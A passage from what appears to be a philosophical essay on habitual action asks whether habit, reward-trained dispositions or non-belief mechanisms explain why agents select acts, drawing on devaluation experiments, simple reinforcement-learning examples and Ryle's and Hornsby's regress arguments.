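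Douskos objects that this account can't explain slips. A driver sets out to visit a friend, stops paying attention, and takes the familiar road to work. If his habit had given him an intention to drive to work, and that intention had guided him there, he would be driving to work intentionally, but he isn't. Clarke could reply that the habit produced an intention that conflicted with the driver's plans. Douskos thinks that such a state wouldn't be a real intention, because intentions are required to be consistent with one's other intentions and beliefs, and the driver has made no mistake in reasoning. This seems too quick, since people can fail to meet a requirement of rationality, and may do so through inattention as well as bad reasoning. Douskos also accepts that the driver made the turn intentionally, so his opponents can appeal to an intention there, and Amaya treats habit as a way of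 executing intentions.

Douskos next objects that once we allow hidden intentions, there is no obvious place to stop. If one starts Sam's shave and another gets him to put on his shoes, there might as well be one for each movement of his fingers as he ties the laces. Clarke would say that Sam needs no separate intention for each movement, because tying one's laces is normally a basic act, something one does without doing anything else as a means to it. But a whole morning routine can run just as automatically. By the same reasoning, it would be a single basic act, and it would no longer be true that Sam's reason for getting dressed is that he is going to work. The objection is a good one against anyone who infers an intention merely from an act's not being an accident, but it would have less force against someone with an independent way of telling which acts are intentional.

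The appeal to policies also fails for many habits. A man who wants to give up sugar for his health may still reach for it out of habit, but he can hardly have a policy of taking sugar. Sam always shaves his right cheek first. He has no particular reason for this and may never have noticed it or decided on it, whereas people normally know their policies because they decided to adopt them. Sam's case is an unusually clear instance of the selection question. He could start with the left cheek, presumably believes that he could, and expects to gain nothing by starting with the right. His beliefs and policies may explain why he shaves, but they don't seem to explain why he starts on that side.

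### What the agent can say about it

One way to tell which habitual acts are intentional is to ask the agent. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, take this approach from Anscombe. They are dissatisfied with philosophers such as Peter Railton and Nomy Arpaly, who hold that people can act from habit and for reasons because unconscious states or processes of the right kind cause what they do. It is hard to say which kind is right. Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that they cause him to loosen his hold, but he doesn't do it for a reason. Causal theorists often deal with such cases by requiring that the agent reason her way to the action or regard her reason as a reason. Kalis and Ometto point out that, according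 to Railton, people acting from habit do neither.

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the agent for her reason for doing it. The question doesn't apply to someone who leans on a doorbell without knowing that she is ringing it. A woman chopping onions, by contrast, can answer that she is making risotto for Christmas dinner. She knows this while she chops, whether or not she thought about it beforehand. Kalis and Ometto argue that people often have this kind of knowledge when they act from habit. A woman who reaches for her running shoes every morning when the clock shows nine can say that she is going for a run. In their view, that is enough for her to be reaching for them intentionally and for a reason.

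Kalis and Ometto accept that some habitual behaviour fails this test. In an often-repeated story, Soviet soldiers on a secret mission landed in Cuba and marched off in perfect formation. If the soldiers didn't know they were marching in formation, they weren't doing it intentionally. Kalis and Ometto also use the test to answer the problem of where to stop. Sam knows he is tying his laces because he is going to work, but he probably couldn't tell us what his left thumb is doing or why.

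However, none of this explains why the runner reached for her shoes. Suppose she seriously injured her knee yesterday and decided not to run. At nine she reaches for her shoes anyway, and says she is going running. Kalis and Ometto suggest that she may have changed her mind, or that she may remember her decision only when someone questions her. In either case she has a reason in Anscombe's sense. But the clock and a long history of running at nine may still have prompted her to reach for the shoes. Kalis and Ometto can allow this, since they agree that familiar cues may set off habitual responses and claim only that the agent can still know what she is doing and why. Their view about which habitual acts are intentional is compatible with habit having selected those acts.

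There is also evidence that people are poor judges of why they act. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports an online experiment on helping with 809 adults and a study of everyday coffee drinking among 112 American students. Habit strength predicted what people did at least as well as inner states such as mood. But participants emphasised inner states when explaining behaviour, even when they had an incentive to be accurate or were explaining other people's behaviour. These studies compared habits with states like mood, not with beliefs about ability, so they aren't a direct test of the belief view.

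Kalis and Ometto reply to evidence of this kind by discussing an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people chose among identical pairs of stockings and then gave reasons that could not have been correct. Kalis and Ometto think these people were wrong about the stockings but right that they were choosing the pair they considered best. This is a fair defence of Anscombe, but the selection question is why they took one pair rather than another just like it, and their answers to that were wrong.

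### Whether habit explanations are empty

In a play by Molière, a candidate in a medical examination explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to put people to sleep. "She did it out of habit" can seem just as uninformative. If a habit is just a tendency to do what one has often done, we seem to have learned only that she did it because she tends to do such things. According to *The Habitual Conception of Action and Social Theory*, the social theorist Stephen Turner had a similar complaint about terms such as "practice", "tradition" and "habitus", which he thought had multiplied without improving explanations of behaviour.

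Caruana, in *Habits and Explanation*, answers the charge by comparing a habit to the elasticity of an eraser. The eraser's molecular structure causes it to bend, but someone who doesn't know the structure still learns something from being told that the eraser is elastic, because only some structures would make it so. Similarly, to say that a student who starts every day with stretching exercises does so from habit is to say that his behaviour has a certain kind of history. Perhaps his mother used to wake him early, and his boarding school reinforced the routine. It also rules out other explanations, such as that he thinks a neighbour is checking on him through a telescope. *Habit and the Explanation of Action* likewise argues that habits are causes in a specifically historical way, though Caruana prefers to say that behaviour manifests a habit, not that the habit causes it.

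The appeal to history shows that habit explanations aren't empty, since they can be false. A woman who takes the same train every day for ten years might do so because she looks up the fastest one each morning, rather than out of habit. But the student's history explains how he acquired the habit better than it explains why he is stretching now. His mother and his school are just as much a part of his history at noon, when he is doing something else.

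A stronger reply is that habit explanations let us predict what the agent would do if things were different. Douskos remarks that a man who regularly goes for a beer after work does not thereby have a habit of going for one after a day at the beach. So if habit explains his trip to the pub, a change of circumstances should make a difference, even if he likes beer just as much. Suppose the woman in the kitchen learns that her teapot leaks. If she has been using it only because she believes that it makes good tea, she should now take a mug, but if she has been using it from habit, she may well reach for it again tomorrow, especially if she is busy talking. In a rented cottage with an identical pot that doesn't leak, she would still believe that the pot makes good tea, but many of the habit's usual cues would be missing. Psychologists use related tests to study habits in animals.

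These predictions are only about what is likely, because someone with a habit may not act on it. But they distinguish habit from belief, at least in principle. There can also be signs of a habit other than the habitual act. Caruana mentions, for example, a man who walks his dog every evening and gets grumpy and restless if he has to stay indoors.

### The feeling of familiarity

An explanation that cites a habit can be informative and still leave it unclear how the habit moves anyone to act. Pain leads people to take painkillers because it hurts, and Hornett asks what plays the corresponding role in habit. He rejects the common answer that habits bypass deliberation because of cases like that of Bert, who thinks over whether to have lunch at a dull bistro or a cold café, can't decide, and goes to the diner where he always eats. Douskos (2018), in *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual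 Acts*, had also argued that automaticity is not the only result of habituation that can explain what people do. In one of his examples, which Hornett discusses, Helen learns that other London hotels are cheaper than her usual one, thinks it over, and goes back to the usual one because she has become attached to it.

Hornett proposes that the force of habit is a feeling of familiarity. On this account, Bert's habit is a tendency to go to the diner at lunchtime for the reason that going there is familiar to him. The feeling makes him aware of this reason and inclines him to act on it. Hornett counts it as a real reason, even if better ones outweigh it, because Bert knows what to expect at the diner but not elsewhere. The account also explains some mistakes, such as when Alice takes out her keys at a friend's front door because doing so wrongly strikes her as the familiar thing to do there.

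Hornett's account makes habit a source of reasons, which brings it closer to the belief view than Owens would accept. Owens holds that someone who treats her habit as a consideration in favour of an act isn't acting from habit. Hornett could say that Bert need not use the diner's familiarity as a premise in his reasoning, but Hornett does think that Bert acts for that reason.

The feeling of familiarity may also be too weak to move an agent in the way Hornett wants. Habits tend to dull experience, so one might expect this feeling to fade too. Hornett replies that the feeling is not a separate sensation, like a tickle, and that fading into the background is part of what it is for a room or a sound to feel familiar. That may be right, but if starting with the right cheek feels familiar to Sam mainly because he doesn't notice it, it is hard to see how the feeling could draw him to that side.

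The proposal has a further problem as an answer to the selection question, because many of the things an agent could do are familiar. The woman has made both tea and coffee in her kitchen hundreds of times. If both feel familiar, the feeling doesn't explain why she is making tea rather than coffee. If Alice takes out her keys at the wrong door, we still need to know why that door made the act feel familiar. Presumably it was because her friend's door is like her own, but then the likeness might have prompted her to take out her keys without any feeling in between.

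### How much habit selects

Habit's best answer to the selection question is therefore the tie between an act and the circumstances in which the agent has repeatedly done it. The tie itself is why Sam starts with his right cheek when he could as easily start with his left. The causal history explains where the tie came from, and a feeling of familiarity may sometimes be part of how it works.

Often a habit explains only part of why an agent acts as they do. Hornett describes Clyde, a mean boss who has a habit of firing someone whenever he is angry. One day he is furious, thinks briefly about whom to fire, and chooses Alex, the employee he dislikes most. His habit explains why he fired Alex rather than leaving him alone, while his deliberation explains why he fired Alex rather than someone else. So there can be more than one selection question about a single act, and the answer to one may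 be a habit while the answer to another is a belief. Wood and colleagues similarly reject the assumption that behaviour must be either completely goal-directed or completely unaffected by goals.

The fact that habits are tied to circumstances doesn't show that ability beliefs are dispensable, either. Anyone who has a habit has done the thing many times and will almost always believe that she can do it. Sam's belief that he can start with either cheek doesn't favour the right one, but a defender of the belief view might say that its role is only to make both sides available to him, and that something else can determine which one he starts with. To show that the belief is dispensable, a habit theorist would need a case in which someone acts from habit without believing that she can do the thing.

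The tie between a habit and its circumstances also doesn't explain which habit an agent acts on when the same circumstances go with more than one. If the woman has often made tea and often made coffee in her kitchen in the morning, the kitchen and the hour are cues for both. One habit would have to be stronger than the other, perhaps because she has acted on it more often or enjoyed the results more.

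## The view that reward trains dispositions to use an ability

According to one old answer, the woman in the kitchen acts on her habit of making tea, rather than her habit of making coffee, because tea has been more rewarding. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by actions such as pulling a loop or pressing a lever, and timed how long they took to get out to some food. A cat would claw and bite at everything until it happened to catch the loop. Over many trials it stopped making the useless movements and escaped sooner. The improvement was mostly gradual, and Thorndike saw no sign that the cats had worked out how the box opened.

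Thorndike's law of effect holds that when a response brings satisfaction, its link to the situation gets stronger, so the response becomes more likely the next time the situation arises. According to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, his less well-known law of exercise holds that people tend to repeat what they have done before, whether or not it was rewarded.

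In the law of effect, food strengthens the link between a situation and a response but is not part of that link. A cat that pulls the loop on its twentieth trial therefore need not expect to get anything by pulling. The cat might instead have learned that pulling the loop opens the box, and pull because it wants to get out and expects pulling to get it out, much as the belief view holds. The two accounts predict the same behaviour on an ordinary trial, because the cat would expect a response that was rewarded before to be rewarded again. To tell them apart, experimenters need a case in which the past rewards were good but the next one would not be.

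### Spoiling the reward

Outcome devaluation tests whether an action declines after the reward it used to earn is made unattractive. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then spoils the food for the rat when it cannot press, either by letting it eat until it is full or by making it ill afterwards. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, for example, rats received 40 free portions of the food on each of three days, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Control rats got salt water injections instead. The next day all the rats had ten minutes with the lever, but pressing it produced no food. Experimenters withhold the food because a rat that got it could learn directly that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without the food, the rat can adjust only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing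 brings this food and that this food is now bad.

Adams and Dickinson carried out the classic experiment in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. Some rats then became ill after eating the earned food, and others after eating the free food, so the two groups differed in which food they had come to dislike. When the lever returned, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed the lever less. They hadn't pressed for that food since coming to dislike it, so the law of effect can't explain why they pressed less. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain that to pass this test an agent must know that the action leads to the outcome and must use its current evaluation of the outcome to decide whether to act.

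A year later, Adams varied the amount of training. Some rats earned 100 rewards by pressing, and others earned 500. Devaluation reduced pressing in the first group. In the second group, the rats that had come to dislike the food pressed about as much as those that still liked it. This result, called the overtraining effect, is the best-known evidence that a habit can take over an action that began as a way of getting something. The effect isn't completely reliable even in rats, since *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* mentions a failure to replicate it. The comparison also doesn't separate Thorndike's two laws, because the rats with 500 rewards had both pressed more and been rewarded more.

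Even rats with little training usually keep pressing to some extent for food they dislike. It is unclear why they would do so if expectation alone controlled their pressing, but devaluing the food should have made no difference if they pressed only from habit. Dickinson proposed that both processes contribute and that the remaining presses were probably habitual.

Lesion studies provide evidence that these are two processes. Killcross and Coutureau (2003) damaged one of two neighbouring areas of the prefrontal cortex in rats. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area ignored devaluation even after little training, while those with damage to the infralimbic area still responded to it even after extensive training. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine found a similar contrast in the striatum, which lies deeper in the brain. Rats with damage to its outer part remained sensitive to devaluation after training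 that made healthy rats insensitive (2004), while rats with damage to its inner part were insensitive after training that left healthy rats sensitive (2005). Some damage therefore made rats more responsive to outcomes than healthy rats, which would be hard to explain if habit were simply what remains when an animal stops paying attention to outcomes. All of these rats could still press the lever, so the damage left the ability in place and changed what led them to exercise it.

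De Wit and colleagues report that when rats could choose between responses during training, they stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive practice, which limits what overtraining can explain. Adams's rats had one lever and one food, so they were learning whether to press, not which of several actions to take. The selection question is usually about agents with several options, and rats in that position may keep tracking what each action brings. But this isn't true of every task with two levers. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press one lever in response to one stimulus and the other lever in response to another. They pressed the correct lever whether or not they had come to dislike the food, so the stimulus seems to have been enough to determine their choice.

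### A worked example

Computer scientists have turned the law of effect into a procedure for learning. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the usual version, called model-free reinforcement learning, in which a learner estimates the average reward of each action from experience and chooses actions with higher estimates more often. Suppose a learner keeps one number, Q, for pressing a lever, and updates it after each press:

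Q becomes Q + 0.5(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and the factor 0.5 means that Q moves halfway towards r each time. If Q starts at 0 and the first three presses each bring a reward of 1, Q rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Suppose the learner can also pull a chain, which has a Q value of 0.125. If it chooses between the two actions in proportion to their Q values, it will press the lever seven times out of eight.

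Suppose someone then spoils the food, so that it is worth 0. Q is still 0.875, because only pressing can change it, so the learner goes on choosing the lever as often as before. If it presses and gets the spoiled food, Q falls to 0.4375, and after another such press to about 0.22. A model-based learner instead stores the information that pressing brings food separately from how much food is worth, and multiplies the two when it chooses. Once it learns that the food is worth nothing, it computes a value of 0 for pressing and stops without having to press again.

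No food comes in the laboratory test, so the model-free learner's Q falls after each press, but it would fall just as fast if the food were still good. Devaluation should affect such a learner only when the food comes back. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats that disliked the food pressed as much as the others while no food was available, but less than the others once pressing produced food again. The result fits the model well but doesn't establish it, because tasting the food may have reminded the rats of what they were pressing for.

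Some computer programs learn in this way. Their designers give them a list of actions and a table of values, and the programs choose an action by looking up its value. The simplest of these programs do not represent what an action will produce, so trained values can select actions without any expectation of a particular outcome. This does not settle whether animals or people ever work this way, and the match with human habits is not close. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that estimated how much people relied on each kind of learning in a separate decision task. As expected, people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, but reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to how well people adjusted.

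### Strength without value

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that model-free learning is the wrong model of habit, because rewards drive model-free learning throughout, whereas habits are supposed to be independent of outcomes. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues raise the same problem, and point out that many psychologists from William James onwards have held that habits form through repetition, whether or not the repeated action was rewarded. If so, a habit doesn't need a stored value.

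A learner could instead store only the strength of its tendency to press. In a simple version, each press moves the strength S halfway towards 1, and each occasion on which the learner does something else moves it halfway towards 0. Three presses take S from 0 to 0.875, the same number as before, but now it would be 0.875 even if no food had ever come. The learners differ most clearly after a fourth press that produces spoiled food:

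| What the learner stores | After three rewarded presses | Food spoiled, no further press | After one press for spoiled food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of pressing | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.4375 |
| Strength of the tendency to press | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |
| What pressing brings, and its worth | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each time the learner in the second row gets food it doesn't want, it becomes more likely to press. It also can't find out which actions are worth doing, since it strengthens whatever it happens to do, so something else has to get it started. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* describes a model in which a habit system learns to predict what the animal will do in a given situation, and so comes to mimic a goal-directed system that does take account of reward. On this account, reward trains dispositions only indirectly. The woman at first makes tea because she expects to enjoy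 it, and making it repeatedly leaves her with a tendency to make it that no longer depends on whether she will enjoy it.

Some evidence from the brain now supports this second kind of learning. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a port on the left or the right depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. They measured dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from reward, in two parts of the striatum. In one part, dopamine rose with unexpected reward, as theories of reward learning predict. In the other part, the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This second signal hardly responded to reward, and did not depend on whether the reward was larger or smaller than expected. It shrank as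 the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how surprising the action was, given the sound.

They also stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice made their choices, which made the mice more likely to repeat the same choice after the same sound. Stimulating the reward-related area in the same way had no such effect. But their modelling and experiments indicate that such a signal can't by itself support learning from reward, and instead stabilises associations that the reward system has helped to establish. This resembles the idea of one system copying another. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) likewise found that a model in which habits grow through repetition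 alone could account for how people learned sequences of actions under time pressure.

If this is right, the view that reward trains dispositions needs revising. Reward would explain why an agent did something often enough to form a habit, and the repetition would explain why the habit is now so strong. The revised view would also give belief a larger role in the history of a habit, since the agent may have repeated the action because of her expectations, though these would still not explain why she does it today.

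### Overtraining people

For a long time, the main evidence that overtraining affects people as it does rats was a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues with 31 participants. Abstract images on a screen indicated which key would earn sweets and which would earn corn chips. Participants trained for either one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days kept pressing.

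De Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times to produce such an effect. In their first experiment, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to the wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal and some had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. On average, responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and longer practice made no significant difference. A version with loud noises and up to 96 trials per signal and a task in which 43 people earned imaginary coins, some of which then lost their value in a "stock market crash", gave much the same result.

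The last two experiments repeated the procedure with snacks, one in New York and one in Amsterdam. In New York, participants with three days of training pressed the keys 8,642 times on average, and those with one day pressed 1,897 times. In Amsterdam, the averages were 11,407 and 2,105. In both cities, people pressed less for a snack after eating their fill of it, and the extra training did not change the size of this drop. De Wit and colleagues had reminded participants every day that they needn't press for food they did not want, which may have helped keep their attention on the outcome. Tricomi's participants were also lying in a brain scanner, which may have been stressful, but a later attempt in a scanner also failed to reproduce the effect.

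Participants did keep pressing to some extent for the snack they were full of, and researchers disagree about why. In two of the later replications, researchers divided participants into groups by how much their behaviour changed, and found that most hardly changed it after either amount of training. They concluded that people form habits in this task within a day, so further training adds little. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspect that many of these people still wanted the food. Participants didn't have to eat what they earned straight away, and someone full of sweets now may want some later.

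Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money. They trained 107 students for one day or three to earn gold bars and diamonds, then announced that gold would now reduce their earnings. After that, 40 of the 52 students with three days of training and 31 of the 55 with one day pressed much less for gold, so longer training went with more sensitivity to the change. The students who changed their behaviour least tended to rate gold more favourably after the announcement. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar correlations when they reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies. The correlations are modest (between 0.20 and 0.32), so they leave much of the persistence unexplained. But they point to a problem with the test. Someone who keeps pressing because she would like the sweets for the journey home is acting on a desire and a belief, but to the experimenter she looks just like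 someone acting from habit.

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth, while another test, contingency degradation, changes whether the action is the way to get it. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) gave people up to 24 two-minute blocks of practice in which a response earned coins with a probability of 0.6 and doing nothing earned none. Then, without warning, doing nothing began to earn coins with a probability of 0.9, so responding cost people money. In the first experiment, responses fell from about 0.90 per second to 0.38 after long practice, and from 0.88 to 0.36 after a quarter as much practice. Two further experiments also found no effect of overtraining. Molinero and colleagues mention rats with brain damage that made them ignore the change in contingency while they still responded to devaluation,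 so knowing what outcome an action brings may be separate from caring about that outcome.

A more successful attempt to produce habits in people took place outside the laboratory. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) gave 133 people a phone game in which they could look for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. Each visit took about ten seconds and had a small cost. On the third day for some and the tenth for others, players got a message that the warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worthless. By their statistical model, visits then fell by about 88% after the short training, but only by about 77% and 72% in the two groups with longer training. Training length had a real but moderate effect, since even the players with ten days of practice stopped most of their visits. The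 effect didn't show up in an index of how far each player had adapted, which averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long.

### Less time to think

Perhaps people do form strong habits in the laboratory but have time to overrule them. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 using a task without devaluation. People learned to press one of four keys for each of four symbols. According to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, one group practised for about 4,000 trials over four days, while another practised for about 40, just until they knew the keys. Both groups then learned that two of the symbols had swapped keys. The group with more practice pressed the old key more often when people had to respond very soon after seeing a symbol, but the groups did not differ when people had more than 600 milliseconds.

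So a trained response can be ready before the agent has worked out what to do, and she will produce it if she has to act then. This is good evidence for a link between a stimulus and a response, but weaker evidence for the law of effect, since the participants had had both more practice and more success with the old responses. The evidence also concerns only a few tenths of a second, and the woman in the kitchen has much longer than that to choose between tea and coffee, though she may not use the time if she is busy with her story.

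Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, tested whether time pressure would also reveal habits in a devaluation test. Over six days, two groups of just under 30 people each completed 1,440 trials of a game in which a character, Sam, had to contact organisations by phone or by bicycle to meet people or see the countryside. For one group, two of the organisations then changed how they wanted Sam to contact them. With less than half a second to prepare, people in this group were right 89% of the time about the organisations that had stayed the same but only 64% about those that had changed. They used the old response 28 percentage points less often when they had over a second to prepare.

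The other group learned that Sam was bored with one of the two rewards, so they should stop responding to the organisations that led to it. Even with the least time, they held back on about 83% of these trials, and more time did not significantly improve this. Hurried people also tend not to respond at all, which could hide a habit. A measure that corrects for this did fall with more time, but only from 0.38 to about 0.32, whereas the corresponding measure in the first group fell from 0.50 to about 0.10. Haste seems to bring out a habit mainly when the agent has to replace one response with another, and much less when she only has to refrain.

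Rafei and colleagues also found that participants' knowledge of which reward each organisation led to got worse during training. Participants' scores on a test of this knowledge fell from 93% on the first day to 79% after six days, though they kept choosing the correct response about 96% of the time. Evidently they didn't need to remember what a response would bring in order to make it, which is roughly what the law of effect predicts. A defender of the belief view can reply that participants still knew that a correct response earned points, and that this was all they needed to know.

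The most vivid everyday evidence comes from Neal and colleagues (2011), who gave cinema audiences fresh or stale popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of the stale popcorn than people with a weak habit, although they too liked it less than fresh popcorn. According to de Wit and colleagues, the strength of the habit made no such difference in a meeting room. *The Problem of Action meets Habitual Processes*, a philosophy lecture, uses the study against the view that actions are events with the right causal relation to an intention. The lecture points out that an intention to eat the stale popcorn would be unconnected to what these people liked and wanted, and would add nothing to the explanation. The study is only suggestive, because the experimenters did not give anyone a popcorn habit, and people who have one may differ in other ways from people who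 don't, for example in how much they mind wasting food.

The lecture also relies on an experiment in which people under stress kept choosing a food they had just eaten their fill of. That evidence now looks weaker, because Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report that when other researchers made the food taste bad instead, people rejected it whether or not they were stressed.

There is fairly strong evidence that, in rats, long training can make an action independent of its current results. The evidence for people is patchy, and is strongest when they are in a hurry or going about their ordinary lives. De Wit and colleagues also point out that all of this evidence is hard to interpret, because someone may persist after devaluation either because her habit is strong or because her control over it is weak, and behaviour alone doesn't show which.

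### Whether a stored value is a belief about what one can do

A defender of the belief view might accept all of this and say that the stored value of an action is a belief. Three rewards raise the learner's number for pressing to 0.875, and disappointing results lower it, much as evidence raises and lowers a person's confidence. The number can also be wrong, as 0.875 is far too high once the food has spoiled. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes such agents as choosing by the "expected long-run value" of their actions, which is naturally read as saying that they believe those actions to be worthwhile. The overtrained rat would then be acting on an outdated belief.

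The contrary answer begins with the fact that the rat refuses the food when someone offers it, yet still presses the lever. The refusal shows that the rat has registered that the food is bad. If it believed that pressing was worthwhile because pressing brings food, this should count against pressing. But the stored value doesn't change, because it contains no information about why pressing was worthwhile. This isn't decisive, since people also sometimes fail to put two of their beliefs together. Whether a state that guides behaviour but is so isolated from everything else can count as a belief depends on what beliefs are in general. Still, the contrast with a less thoroughly trained rat is clear, since that rat stops pressing as soon as the food is bad, as if it had drawn a conclusion.

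Even if a stored value is a belief, it doesn't seem to be an ability belief. Suppose the lever jams, so that the learner pushes it but no food comes. The reward is 0, and Q falls from 0.875 to 0.4375. Q falls by the same amount if the lever works but the food container is empty. The learner has become unable to press the lever in the first case but not in the second, so Q can't be a belief about whether the learner is able to press. At most it is a belief about how well things go when the learner tries. Schwarz's case of Bob and the light switch had a similar result, since Bob's doubt about whether he could turn on the light became a doubt about what would follow from pressing the button.

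The defender could instead locate the ability belief in the learner's having a number for pressing at all. A learner with no entry for flying will never choose to fly, so perhaps the list of entries represents what it can do. In a computer program, though, the designer normally supplies this list, and the program can't come to doubt it or be surprised by it. If the lever jams for good, the entry for pressing stays on the list with a value close to 0. The list does prevent the chaotic guesswork that Vetter describes, because it limits what the learner will try. But it can do this without representing anything as possible or impossible, just as a menu limits what diners order without representing what the kitchen could cook.

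A learner that stores only strengths has even less resembling a belief about value, since those strengths don't depend on how well anything turned out. Its strength for pressing might still count as a prediction that it will press in this situation. Greenstreet and colleagues assume that their mice make predictions of this kind, since they take the dopamine signal to measure how far an action departs from what was predicted. Such a habit isn't an intention on Marušić and Schwenkler's account. They hold that an intention is a belief that one will do something, but they require the belief to come from practical reasoning, and this prediction comes from repetition.

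In this research, the strongest evidence for the belief view comes from rats with little training. Their behaviour is good evidence that they represent pressing as a way to get a particular food, which is at least very like a means belief. But devaluation changes what the food is worth to the rat, and contingency degradation changes what pressing brings. Neither changes whether the rat is able to press. So even the experiments that favour the belief view support it only as a view about means and outcomes, and don't test whether the rat also has to believe that it can press.

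The law of effect also explains little about how the rat presses. A rat can press the lever with either paw, from slightly different positions and with more or less force, and all these presses count as the same response and earn the same food. Reward may explain why the rat presses the lever rather than pulls the chain, but something still has to determine which movements it makes on a given occasion.

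## The view that intentions are carried out by mechanisms that are not beliefs

A rat presumably doesn't deliberate about which paw to use to press a lever. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that people can't settle everything they do by thinking about it either. He rejected the idea that acting intelligently means considering a proposition about how to act and then putting it into practice.

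### Ryle's regress

Suppose the idea is right, and that the woman in the kitchen warms her teapot intelligently. It seems to follow that she could never have begun:

1. Before she warmed the pot, she considered a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering a proposition is also something she does, and she can do it intelligently or stupidly. It would be stupid to consider the instructions for cleaning the oven.
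3. So if she did it intelligently, she had first considered a proposition about which propositions to consider.
4. That act of considering needed another one before it, and so on without end.

Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is a matter of having certain dispositions, and that it differs in kind from knowing facts.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who revived intellectualism in 2001, reject the first step. Bach explains their reply in his review of Stanley's later book *Know How* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They hold that knowledge of a fact can affect action directly, just as it affects reasoning, whereas Ryle assumed that it has no effect on what a person does until she separately brings it to mind. The woman pours water over the leaves because she knows that this makes tea, and she can do it while talking about her holiday.

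The comparison with reasoning comes from a story by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion until someone adds, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows. When someone adds it, the tortoise asks for another. The usual moral is that drawing a conclusion takes a capacity that no extra premise can replace. This helps Stanley against Ryle, but it also suggests a reply to him. Even if the woman never consciously considers her belief about making tea, something has to put that belief to use, and it can't always be another belief.

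Intellectualists can accept the counter-reply, because an agent's know-how may consist in a belief even if she needs something besides that belief to act. But they then have to say how much this other thing contributes. On Stanley and Williamson's account, someone knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and thinks of that way in a "practical" manner. They need the last condition because a person can watch a cyclist, know that *that* is a way to ride, and still fall off. Bach complains that Stanley says little about what practical thinking is. If it partly consists in having a motor system that can produce the movements, then intellectualism already includes a mechanism that isn't a belief.

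### Ann and the light switch

In *Knowledge and Abilities in Action*, Hornsby argues that explanations of action have to mention abilities as well as beliefs. Ann flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that the switch works it. But she wouldn't have flipped it if someone had glued her fingers together, however much she wanted the light. We rarely mention her ability, just as we rarely mention the oxygen a fire needs when we say that a short circuit started it. Hornsby thinks it would be "a sort of magic" if a desire and a belief were enough by themselves.

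A defender of the belief view might try to replace the ability with more beliefs, such as Ann's belief that she can flip the switch by moving her finger. One difficulty is that beliefs can be false. If the switch controls the fan, Ann may still flip it, but she won't turn on the light. So to explain her turning on the light, we need the facts that this switch controls the light and that she can flip it. This is a good point about success, but as with Susie's smoking, it does little to answer the selection question.

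The other, more serious difficulty is a regress. Ann turns on the light by flipping the switch, and flips the switch by moving her finger. If everything she did required a belief about how to do it by doing something else, she would need infinitely many beliefs to do anything. The regress arises even if she never considers any of these beliefs, so Stanley's reply to Ryle doesn't stop it. Hornsby concludes that there must be some things agents are "simply able" to do.

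These things needn't be tiny movements. A person walking has to lift her right leg at a certain moment, but knowing that the moment has come isn't what makes her lift it. Similarly, nearly all English speakers end "dogs" and "cats" with different sounds, but very few are aware of it.

Stanley and Williamson could answer that a speaker who can't describe how she produces the sounds still knows, of some way of producing them, that it is a way for her to do it. Against this, Hornsby imagines two people typing "Afghanistan". Kim can type but has never typed this word before. Jo has practised it hundreds of times but hasn't yet learned where most of the letters are. Their fingers move in just the same way. If someone points at either of them and says "that is a way to type", he seems to pick out the same way of typing, yet Kim knows how to type and Jo doesn't. Perhaps there is a more general way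 of typing that only Kim uses, but we couldn't tell what it is by watching this performance.

The regress shows that an agent must do some things without a belief about the means, but it doesn't show that she does them without believing that she can. Ann's belief that she can move her finger isn't about any means of moving it, so it doesn't lead to a further belief. A defender of the belief view can therefore hold that she is simply able to move her finger and also believes that she can. But this belief doesn't specify how the finger is to move.

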